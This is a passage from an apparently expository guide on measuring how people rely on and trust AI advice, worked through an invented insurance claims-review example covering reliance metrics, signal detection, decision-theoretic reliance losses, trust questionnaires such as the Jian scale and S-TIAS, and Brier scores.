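These ratios depend, awkwardly, on how many claims the reviewer and the AI agreed on from the start. The 93, 85 and 94 come from subtracting each count from all 100 claims, including the 66 with initial agreement. If the evaluator drops those 66, the aversion ratio falls from 0.43 to 0.33, although the reviewer's behavior is the same. RAIR and RSR do not change.

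Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, ten report RAIR, nine RSR, eight agreement and eight switch fraction. Thirteen report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance, so researchers have evidently worried more about people following the AI too much than too little. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so RAIR and RSR are probably less common in the field than in this sample.

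Nearly all of these studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI, which limits how much the insurer can learn from the published values. Novices often cannot tell when advice is wrong, so RSR from crowd workers may be a poor guide to the RSR of people who have settled claims for ten years.

### How many AI errors a test needs

The invented test has 100 claims, but its RSR of 0.50 comes from only 12 of them. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works reasonably well in small samples, runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. The reviewer might therefore give up anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of their right answers when the AI contradicts them. RAIR comes from 22 claims, and its interval of about 0.47 to 0.84 is not much narrower.

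For a proportion near one half and *n* cases, the Wilson interval extends

1.96 / (2 × √(*n* + 3.84))

on either side. To know RSR to within 0.10, the evaluator needs about 93 claims that the reviewer got right and the AI got wrong. At 12 per 100, that takes roughly 775 claims.

The more accurate the AI is, the more claims the evaluator needs. If the AI is right on 95 claims in 100, and the reviewer alone would judge three of the other five correctly, each batch of 100 supplies three useful claims and the evaluator needs about 3,100 in total. If the AI is right on 99 in 100 and the reviewer alone still gets three fifths of the rest right, the total rises to about 15,500. An insurer with a very accurate system may not know, even after months of use, whether its reviewers would catch a mistake.

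Pooling reviewers helps, but less than the increase in cases suggests. If 50 similar reviewers judge the same 100 claims, the evaluator has about 600 cases instead of 12, but they all come from the same 20 AI errors. If a few of those errors are glaring, the measured RSR will be higher than the RSR for errors the AI makes next month. The analysis therefore has to treat both the reviewers and the claims as samples.

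The evaluator can also include more claims that the AI gets wrong. This is efficient, but a reviewer who sees an AI error on every second claim will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work. As a compromise, the evaluator can let reviewers get used to the AI's normal accuracy and add the extra errors late in the session.

Logs of real work contain far more cases than an experiment. Lee suggests computing several measures from these logs, including how often people accept wrong advice and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. When the right answer arrives months later or is expensive to establish, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or tracking indirect measures, such as how often people disagree with the AI or escalate a case. A falling rate of disagreement could mean either that people increasingly over-rely on the AI or that the AI has improved.

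### Telling good advice from bad

If the reviewer's RSR rises and RAIR falls after a training course, the reviewer may simply be following the AI less, without having learned anything about when it fails. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found this pattern when they always showed people a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation. Over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, over-reliance sometimes fell without under-reliance rising.

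Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general tendency to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice by treating right advice as the signal. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept when they started out wrong, which is RAIR. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept when they started out right, which is 1 − RSR. The standard formulas are

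*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes *d*′ as the distance between the averages of signal and noise. For the invented reviewer, with a hit rate of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, *d*′ is 0.47 and *c* is −0.24. A *d*′ of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell right advice from wrong at all, and 0.47 is not far above that. The negative *c* means that the reviewer leans towards accepting.

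Leaning towards acceptance is not necessarily a fault. *Beyond AI advice* finds that a neutral tendency is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when the person is. It also gives a formula for the team's accuracy. With *H* for the person's accuracy and *A* for the AI's, it amounts to

team = *H* × *A* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × RSR + (1 − *H*) × *A* × RAIR.

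The formula assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. They nearly are in the invented case, and the formula gives the correct team accuracy, 0.56 + 0.07 + 0.16 = 0.79. If the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, the team's accuracy would reach only 85%.

A small number of AI errors is a problem here too. A reviewer who kept all 12 right answers would have a false-alarm rate of zero, and *z* would be infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. With 12 cases, the corrected rate is 0.5 / 13, which gives a *z* of −1.77. With three cases, it is 0.5 / 4, which gives a *z* of −1.15. Two perfect records would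 therefore differ by about 0.6 in *d*′, which is more than the invented reviewer's score.

### The decision-theoretic alternative

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in the usual metrics. If a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person should apparently have followed the AI more often. Yet researchers who examine such teams often find that people lost most by accepting wrong advice, and conclude that those people over-relied on the AI. In the example of the invented reviewer, the team gets 79 claims right and the AI alone gets 80, but traditional over-reliance is 70%.

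Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, then picks the answer with the better expected payoff. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. For the invented reviewer, this equals the switch fraction of 62%. People over-rely if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-rely if it is lower.

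To compute the ideal, the evaluator has to decide how much anyone could know about a claim before the truth comes out. Suppose that 24 of the 34 disagreements concern routine claims, on which the AI is right 19 times, and ten concern unusual claims, on which it is right three times. The ideal decision-maker can tell routine claims from unusual ones but knows nothing more. The calculation then has four steps:

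1. The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Here that is the AI, with 80.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. Following the AI on routine claims and the reviewer on unusual ones gives 58 + 19 + 7 = 84. This means going with the AI in 24 of 34 disagreements, or 71%.
3. The next score is the best that anyone could expect while going with the AI exactly as often as the reviewer did, 21 times. Using all 21 on routine claims gives 82.25 on average.
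4. The reviewer's actual score with the AI is 79.

The drop from 84 to 82.25 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The drop from 82.25 to 79 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here four claims, which gives 0.44 and 0.81. These add up to more than 1 because the team did worse than the baseline.

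By this standard the reviewer follows the AI too rarely, even though the traditional metric puts their over-reliance at 70%. The larger problem is that they follow it on the wrong claims. Making the reviewer more sceptical of AI would probably do harm.

The size of the losses depends on what information the ideal decision-maker has. If it knew the right answer to every claim, the benchmark would be 92, and the losses would be one claim for reliance and 12 for discrimination. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an upper bound, because it fits the ideal decision-maker to chance patterns in the data. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases, as the example does with routine and unusual claims.

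Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this barely reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly have improved on it, so the experiment was a poor test of complementarity.

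Signal detection is much easier to use, since an evaluator who has RAIR and RSR can quickly compute *d*′ and *c* from them. But a *d*′ of 0.47 does not show how many claims reviewers got wrong because of poor judgement, or whether anyone could have done better. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors follow no pattern, people cannot detect them and should follow either the AI or their own judgement, whichever is better on average. In that case, a reviewer with a *d*′ of zero could not have done better. The decision-theoretic method can show this, because its benchmark would be no higher than its baseline. It also weights mistakes by how much they matter, so a wrong choice between two answers that looked equally good counts for little. But it needs a model of what people could have known, and with only a few hundred cases that model will be rough.

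### Numerical answers

Guo and colleagues' framework assumes that the person picks either their own answer or the AI's. With numbers, people often settle somewhere in between. The usual metric is then the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose the reviewer also estimates repair costs. The reviewer's first estimate is $4,000, the AI's is $5,000 and the reviewer's final estimate is $4,600. The weight of advice is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer adopted it.

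The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and it can give extreme values when they are close. If the AI had suggested $4,050 and the reviewer had moved to $4,200 for some other reason, the weight would be 4. Researchers often cap such values at 1 or drop them, and an evaluator should report doing either. An average can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from people who always move halfway to the advice or from people who fully adopt it half the time and ignore it otherwise.

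Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not show whether the advice deserved the weight. If neither the person nor the AI is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best fixed weight is

*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²),

where *s* is the typical size (standard deviation) of the person's errors and *a* that of the AI's. If the reviewer is typically off by $600 and the AI by $300, the best weight is 0.8, and a reviewer who averages 0.6 gives the AI too little.

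The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the person's first answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was further from their own judgement, though in another study clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. Two AI systems may therefore get different average weights just because one more often gives advice that is far from people's first answers.

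### Whether asking for a first answer changes the behaviour

RAIR, RSR and the weight of advice all require people to give a first answer before they see the advice, which may change the behaviour being measured. Someone who has just answered "valid" may defend that answer to stay consistent. They may also have thought harder about the claim than they normally would. Some researchers require a first answer specifically to make people think before they see the advice. A test that requires one could therefore underestimate over-reliance at work, where the recommendation is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the claim.

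There is little direct evidence on how answering before seeing the AI's advice affects reliance. Only four of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review showed the advice at once, and two of those also collected first answers. Fogliato and colleagues compared seeing the advice at once with answering first in an online experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without making people better at choosing when to rely. However, this is a single experiment, and people who saw the advice at once had no recorded first answer, so their reliance level has to be estimated another way.

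An evaluator worried about this can randomly assign half of the reviewers to see the advice immediately, then measure final accuracy, agreement and traditional over-reliance in both halves. If the results match, giving a first answer probably does little harm.

Another option is to measure this without collecting first answers. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* describes how people can apply a different threshold depending on what a decision aid indicates. A reviewer might need only slight evidence to reject a claim that the AI has marked invalid, but strong evidence to reject one that it has marked valid. The gap between the two thresholds shows how much the AI influences the reviewer, and an evaluator can estimate it from the reviewer's final answers and the correct answers.

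An evaluator who does collect first answers can estimate how many changes come from reconsideration alone by asking for a second answer on some claims without showing any advice. If reviewers often change their minds without advice, RAIR will look better than it should and RSR will look worse than it should.

### Reliance without a single piece of advice

All the metrics so far need advice that is either right or wrong, or is at least a number. Someone who builds a website with a coding assistant gets neither, so *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the work the person handed to the assistant.

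Their software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps, such as editing a style sheet or reading an error message. A model marks the steps that involved AI. It then replaces each of these with the steps that an average person would have needed to reach the same point without AI. If the real workflow has *n* steps and the imagined one has *m*,

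Offloading Score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

For example, a hypothetical workflow has six steps, two of which use AI. Without AI, a person would have needed three steps in place of the first AI step and five in place of the second. The imagined workflow without AI therefore has 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 steps. The score is (12 − 6) / 12 = 0.5, so the AI saved half of the steps.

Since the score depends on imagined steps, Padmakumar and colleagues first checked whether those steps were plausible. They asked 20 participants to each rate five replacement steps from their own workflows. The participants agreed that over 60% of the replacements were reasonable and disagreed for 15%. The scores changed little when the researchers used a smaller model or reworded some steps.

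They then replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the AI-assisted steps with the human versions, which should lower the score. It fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9%, respectively. According to the formula, the score should fall roughly in proportion to the share of steps replaced, so the last drop is smaller than expected.

The main test used time pressure, which earlier research had found to increase reliance on tools. Forty freelance developers each had either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (*p* = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher with one hour, at 0.152 compared with 0.052, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (*p* = 0.072). Self-rated mental demand was almost the same in both groups.

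Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score detects reliance better than the older measures. The evidence is thin, because with 40 people the difference between a *p*-value of 0.018 and one of 0.072 could easily be due to chance. A much simpler figure from the same recordings, the proportion of steps that involved AI, also separated the groups (16.4% and 9.7%, *p* = 0.03), and it requires no imagined workflow.

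Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the score. It measures mental effort by counting steps, although a minute of hard debugging may take more thought than an hour of routine typing. It also assumes an average user, so an expert who could have written the code in two steps gets the same credit for offloading as a beginner who could not have written it at all.

Handing work to the AI can be sensible, so a high offloading score is not evidence of over-reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore compared these scores with how well the developers answered ten questions about their own code. The correlation was weak (−0.145), but it strengthened to −0.440 when they excluded a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Some of these developers said they had used the AI for features they did not know how to build. That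 is a sensible explanation, but the researchers picked out the cluster after seeing the data, so a new study needs to confirm the stronger correlation.

The labels that accompany the score may be more useful to an evaluator than the score. A model classifies what the person did with each piece of AI output, and its labels matched human judgements 81% of the time. Developers with one hour reused the output directly in 25.6% of interactions and rejected it in 15.6%. With four hours, they reused it in 11.9% and rejected it in 22.8%. These rates resemble a switch fraction for open-ended work, and neither measure shows whether the output was good. To account for quality, an evaluator can plant known errors in an AI draft and count how many the person removes.

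## Trust questionnaires

Because trust is an attitude, evaluators usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) cites a review by Kohn and colleagues (2021), who found 30 separate scales as well as many single questions. They warn that researchers too often use a few popular scales that may be flawed, and that newcomers tend to write their own without validating them.

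The most popular scale by far consists of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Researchers call it the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA), the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) or the Jian scale.

### Where the Jian scale came from

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the scale from a study of words, reported in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). First, seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words related to trust and described trust and distrust in their own words, which produced a list of 96 words. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people each rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the 30 most strongly related words.

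Ten of those 30 people made the comparisons with automated systems in mind. A cluster analysis of their ratings sorted the words into 12 groups by similarity, and the researchers turned each group into a statement. "Cruel" and "harm" became a statement about harmful outcomes. A larger group that included "honesty", "reliability", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable".

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable".

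Nobody in these experiments rated an actual machine, and Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validation. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gave the scale's development six out of 13 points. They found no test of reliability or validity in the 2000 paper, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the final statements or only the words they were based on.

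### One score or two

Jian and colleagues found that words' ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at about −0.95, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. Because the correlation is across words, it shows that the two terms have opposite meanings. "Honesty", for example, scored high for trust and low for distrust, and "deception" the reverse. The correlation doesn't rule out that a person can find a system dependable and also be wary of it.

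Researchers score the scale in two ways. For a single trust score, they reverse the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 answers. For separate trust and distrust scores, they average the seven trust answers and the five distrust answers separately, without reversing any.

Suppose the claims reviewer in the invented example fills in the scale on the first day with the AI adviser and again after a month. The scale's statements are shortened here.

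| Invented answers (1 to 7) | First day | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 2 | 2 |
| Underhanded | 2 | 2 |
| I am suspicious of it | 2 | 5 |
| I am wary of it | 2 | 6 |
| Harmful outcome | 2 | 2 |
| I am confident in it | 4 | 5 |
| Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| Dependable | 4 | 6 |
| Reliable | 4 | 6 |
| I can trust it | 4 | 5 |
| I am familiar with it | 4 | 5 |
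| **Single trust score** | **4.83** | **4.83** |
| **Separate trust score** | **4.0** | **5.0** |
| **Separate distrust score** | **2.0** | **3.4** |

An insurer that used the single score would conclude that a month of work with the AI had not changed the reviewer's opinion. The separate scores show that trust and distrust both rose. Perhaps the reviewer has found that the AI does well on routine claims and badly on unusual ones. Scharowski and colleagues give a similar example of someone who lets a chatbot write poems but always checks its scientific references. They consider high trust combined with high distrust the best state, if the system deserves both.

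Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, describe a US Army study in which twenty people worked with four versions of a simulated agent that helped them identify threats. In one version the agent showed what it had inferred from the person's input, and in another the person had to fill in the missing reasoning. Trust in the second of these versions was lower on the scale's single score (*p* < 0.01). When trust and distrust were scored separately, the drop in trust was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.06) and distrust did not change significantly.

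Wright and colleagues see this as a reason to keep the trust and distrust scores separate, but it is also a reason to be careful with small samples. Trust fell by 0.66 points and distrust rose by 0.41, as expected if they are opposites. The single score may have given the clearer result only because it averages more answers.

### What the validation studies found

Scharowski and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each of their 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The chatbot answered simple questions correctly in one version and stated that 50 is more than 5,000 in the other. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale with the word "AI" in place of "system".

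The scale clearly distinguished good AI from bad. Average trust scores were 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and average distrust scores were 2.31 and 4.81, respectively. The model with separate trust and distrust factors fit better than the single-factor model, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.103 compared with 0.157, but neither met the target of below 0.06.

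Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 between the ratings of words. Much of the −0.70 reflects the contrast between the good and bad AI, which pushed the two scores in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who saw the same video. An evaluator who studies a single AI has no such contrast, so merging the scores would lose more information than the −0.70 suggests.

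Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against reverse-scoring the distrust items or computing a total score. They recommend reporting the trust and distrust averages separately and checking that the two-factor structure holds in each new study, or sharing the data if the sample is too small to test this.

McGrath and colleagues drew a different conclusion from similar results. In each of two studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan. The first study varied how well the AI performed, and the second varied its integrity, meaning whether it acted fairly and in the user's interest. Single trust scores were higher for the better AI by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations in the first study and by 1.5 to 2.5 in the second, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large.

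These effects are large partly because the conditions differed so much. A scale that separates a competent assistant from a very poor one may not detect an update that raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, which is the kind of change an insurer would want to evaluate.

McGrath and colleagues also asked people whether they would use the AI and follow its recommendations. Trust scores, the AI's quality, and people's backgrounds and general tendency to trust together accounted for more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. However, people answered both sets of questions one after the other, and "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation", so some of the agreement between trust scores and intentions probably comes from the similarity of the questions.

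Participants in both validations watched or read about an AI rather than working with it. They had no time pressure and nothing to lose if the AI was wrong. Wright and colleagues' data are closer to real use, with 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with agents in simulations. The items again formed separate trust and distrust factors, but this doesn't show whether the scores match what people do when they rely on an AI at work.

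### Which scoring to use

McGrath and colleagues found two factors as well, but they defend the single score on the grounds that the 12 items have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 and therefore measure something similar. This argument is weak. From the alphas that Scharowski and colleagues report (0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items), the average correlation between two items is about 0.69 within the trust set and 0.59 within the distrust set. If trust and distrust had nothing to do with each other, all correlations between the sets would be zero, and the average over all 66 pairs of items would still be 0.31. The formula given earlier then yields

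alpha = 12 × 0.31 / (1 + 11 × 0.31) = 0.84.

A respectable alpha is therefore possible even for a scale that combines two unrelated things.

Their better argument is that the second factor may come from the wording, because all the distrust items are unfavourable to the system and all the trust items are favourable. Some people skim and miss the change of direction after the fifth item, and others tend to agree with whatever they read. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this is possible but think that theory supports a real distinction. They also point out that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, each pair of figures should differ only in sign.

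However, a habit of giving high ratings to everything would produce the same pattern, because it would strengthen the positive correlations and weaken the negative ones. In all four versions of Wright and colleagues' task, people with higher trust scores thought the agent made fewer errors, but distrust was significantly related to perceived errors in only one version. The study had only 20 participants, so this difference is suggestive at most.

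The evidence does not settle whether distrust is a separate attitude, but an evaluator can choose a scoring method anyway. Evaluators should report the trust and distrust averages separately, since this takes no extra work and the averages cannot be recovered from a single score. They should add the single score, which can be computed from the averages, only for comparison with older studies. The single score loses little information when trust and distrust move in opposite directions by similar amounts, but it hides the main result when they move together, as in the invented case.

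The last item, "I am familiar with the system", is a potential problem under either method. Wright and colleagues found that it fitted the other items least well and suggest rewording or dropping it. In a study that runs for months, familiarity will rise whatever people think of the AI, raising the trust score.

### Item order and rewording

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias may be widespread. The order of the items is a likely cause. The first five are negative statements about the system, and someone who has just denied that a program is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may rate it more favourably on the rest.

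A constant bias matters little when an evaluator compares two groups who filled in the same form, but it matters a lot when someone treats an average score of 5 as proof that staff trust the system. Randomizing the item order for each person spreads the effect out, but the scores are then no longer strictly comparable with those from the original form.

Researchers often alter the wording too. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the trust questionnaires they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure. Some studies keep the original wording. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of AI-assisted office work, kept even the instruction to rate one's impression "while operating a machine".

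The mildest change is replacing "system" with "AI". Scharowski and colleagues made this change, so their results apply to the reworded version. But they cite evidence that what a technology is called affects how people judge it, so a reviewer might rate "the claims program" differently from "the AI".

Other changes alter what the items are about. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) asked about "the explanation" instead of the system, with statements such as "I can trust this explanation". A person can trust an explanation because it accurately shows that the AI's answer is a guess, and trust the AI less as a result. Validation of the original items is not evidence that the reworded items are valid.

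Researchers also commonly reverse some items to catch people who agree with everything. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reversed three items of a different trust scale, by Hoffman and colleagues. One item was changed from saying that the system is efficient because it works very quickly to saying that it is inefficient because it works very slowly. These are not exact opposites, since many systems are neither very fast nor very slow. Adding negative items to a scale may also create a second factor that reflects the wording more than trust.

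If an evaluator has to change a questionnaire's wording, changing only the noun is safest. The evaluator should then publish the exact items and recheck Cronbach's alpha and the factor structure.

### Whether different scales measure the same thing

Two trust scales may not agree. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Jian scale with one by Chancey and colleagues, which follows Lee and See's theory of trust and has items on what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. They used data from 129 students who had filled in both scales during flight-simulator experiments.

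The two scales were only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust items predicted all three parts of the other scale to a small or moderate degree, but its distrust items predicted none of them. In one of the experiments, people doing three tasks at once reported more trust in the automation on the Jian scale than people doing two, while the other scale showed no difference. A researcher's conclusion would therefore have depended on which scale they used. The automation was a simple warning system, so the gap between the scales may be different for a chatbot.

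This makes it risky to pool or compare trust scores from different questionnaires, even after converting them to the same range. It also means an evaluator should read a questionnaire's items to decide whether they match the question, since its title is a poor guide.

### Newer scales for AI and language models

The Jian scale uses the same items for every system, and some of them, such as "The system provides security", don't suit a writing assistant. Several research groups have therefore written new scales. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) introduced the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a six-item scale tested on 1,000 people in the United States. It has an emotional factor, closeness to the model, and a cognitive factor, reliance. The items measure what people report, not what they do. The two-factor model fitted the data very well,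 with a root mean square error of 0.046.

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, wrote eight items, each about a different quality of a language model, such as truthfulness, privacy or compliance with the law. Among 752 users in the United Kingdom, the items formed one factor with an alpha of 0.90. Yankouskaya and colleagues say the scale measures perceived trustworthiness, meaning people's judgement of the model's qualities, rather than trust. Someone may think poorly of a model and still depend on it because they have no alternative. Few users can know whether a model's developer obeys the law, so the answers to some items probably reflect a general impression of the product. That would help explain why items about such different qualities form a single factor.

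*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four dimensions of trust: emotional trust, perceived risk, competence, and benevolence with integrity. Trust correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI and at 0.38 with self-reported signs of addiction to it, so a high score is not always desirable. Some items worked differently from country to country, so it is unsafe to compare raw national averages.

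The number of dimensions varies between scales and often differs from what the designers expected. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with 14 items on five topics, and a pilot with 127 people pointed to three factors. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) tested an 11-item scale that theory divides into benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so the researchers merged them. People may not distinguish an AI's good intentions from its honesty.

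Most of this evidence comes from surveys about language models in general or the one the respondent uses most. It is useful for comparing attitudes between groups. The Jian scale has stronger support for measuring whether trust responds to system quality, because researchers have varied the quality of the AI and found that scores changed.

### Long scale, short scale or single question

Twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly. If the invented reviewer filled in the full scale after every ten claims, 100 claims would require 120 ratings of the AI, and the constant questions might themselves make the reviewer more suspicious. McGrath and colleagues therefore produced the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). It averages three items from the long scale, each rated from 1 to 7:

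- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

The researchers chose items for the short scale that correlated closely with the rest of the long scale and with people's intentions to use the AI. They then tested the short scale in two new studies, with 182 and 180 people, again using descriptions of a good or bad assistant. Some participants received the short scale and the others the long one. The better assistant scored higher on both versions, whether it was better in performance or integrity, and the short scale predicted intentions about as well as the long one.

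The S-TIAS is a short measure of trust with no distrust items. In the invented case, the reviewer's average on its three items would rise from 4.0 to 5.3 over the month, and the insurer would not learn that the reviewer had also become wary. The scale also has no items directly about integrity, so an evaluator who suspects that staff find the AI unfair or manipulative needs other questions.

The three-item scale's alpha of 0.97 implies that its items correlate at about 0.92 on average, so they are nearly the same question. By the formula for alpha, a single item would also have a reliability of about 0.92. However, these figures come from a sample in which half the people read about a good assistant and half about a bad one. A single item would be less reliable among people who all use the same AI, because their opinions differ less and chance variation in their answers matters more. Scharowski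 and colleagues advise against single items for something as complex as trust, and McGrath and colleagues planned a separate validation of one.

The full scale, with both averages, suits the start and end of a study, when there is time and the evaluator wants to know what people distrust as well as how much they trust. The S-TIAS suits repeated measurement, for example after each batch of claims or each week of use. A single question makes sense when the evaluator needs a rating after every case, or when even a half-minute interruption would disturb the work. It is better for tracking a group's average over time than for judging one person, and the evaluator should keep its wording the same. For the 100 claims, the insurer could give the full scale before the first claim and after the last, and ask "I can trust the AI assistant" after every ten claims. That makes 34 ratings in total.

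## Comparing stated trust with the AI's accuracy and with behaviour

Suppose the reviewer's answers to a trust questionnaire average 5 out of 7, and the AI is right on 80% of claims. These two numbers don't show whether the reviewer trusts the AI too much, too little or about the right amount, because they have no common unit. The 5 measures how strongly the reviewer agrees with statements such as "I can trust it", while the 80% measures how often the AI is right.

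Rescaling the 5 does not solve the problem. Dividing it by 7 gives 71%, and allowing for a scale that starts at 1 gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 67%, but the reviewer stated neither percentage. Researchers sometimes make this kind of conversion anyway. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) rescaled scores from a 30-item trust questionnaire to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with the accuracy of an AI that classified skin lesions. On that scale, an average answer of 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75. Comparing that number with the AI's accuracy treats agreement with the statements as an estimate that the AI was right 75% of the time.

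### Asking for a probability

To compare stated trust with the AI's accuracy, evaluators can ask people how likely the AI is to be right. They can ask once about the whole task ("Of the next 100 claims, how many will the AI get right?") or after each recommendation ("How likely is it that this recommendation is right?"). Asking once takes seconds but shows only whether trust matches the AI's accuracy on average. Asking after each recommendation also shows whether people trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

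Let *p* be the probability that the reviewer states for a claim, and let *o* be 1 if the AI is right on that claim and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measures are then

mean bias = average of *p* − share of recommendations that are right

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

discrimination = average *p* when the AI is right − average *p* when it is wrong.

In the invented case, the reviewer states an average trust of 91% for the 80 claims that the AI gets right and 86% for the 20 that it gets wrong. The overall average is 0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × 86 = 90%. The AI's accuracy is 80%, so the reviewer's trust is 10 points too high overall, and it is only 5 points higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

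The Brier score depends on the individual answers. Suppose that the reviewer only ever says 100% or 80%:

| Stated probability (invented) | Claims | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 44 | 6 | 88% |
| 80% | 50 | 36 | 14 | 72% |

The 44 claims on which the reviewer was certain and the AI was right add nothing to the Brier score. The six on which the reviewer was certain and the AI was wrong add 1 each. The other 50 add 0.04 each when the AI was right and 0.64 each when it was wrong. The score is (6 + 36 × 0.04 + 14 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.164, where 0 would be perfect. Someone who said 80% every time would score 0.160, slightly better than the reviewer did by judging each claim separately.

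A standard decomposition shows why:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *a*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the AI's accuracy. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims that turned out right at that probability. (Statisticians call it "reliability", which has nothing to do with the reliability of a questionnaire.) Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall accuracy, so it rises with discrimination. For the reviewer, the sum is 0.0104 − 0.0064 + 0.16 = 0.164. The reviewer can tell good advice from bad a little, but loses more by being overconfident.

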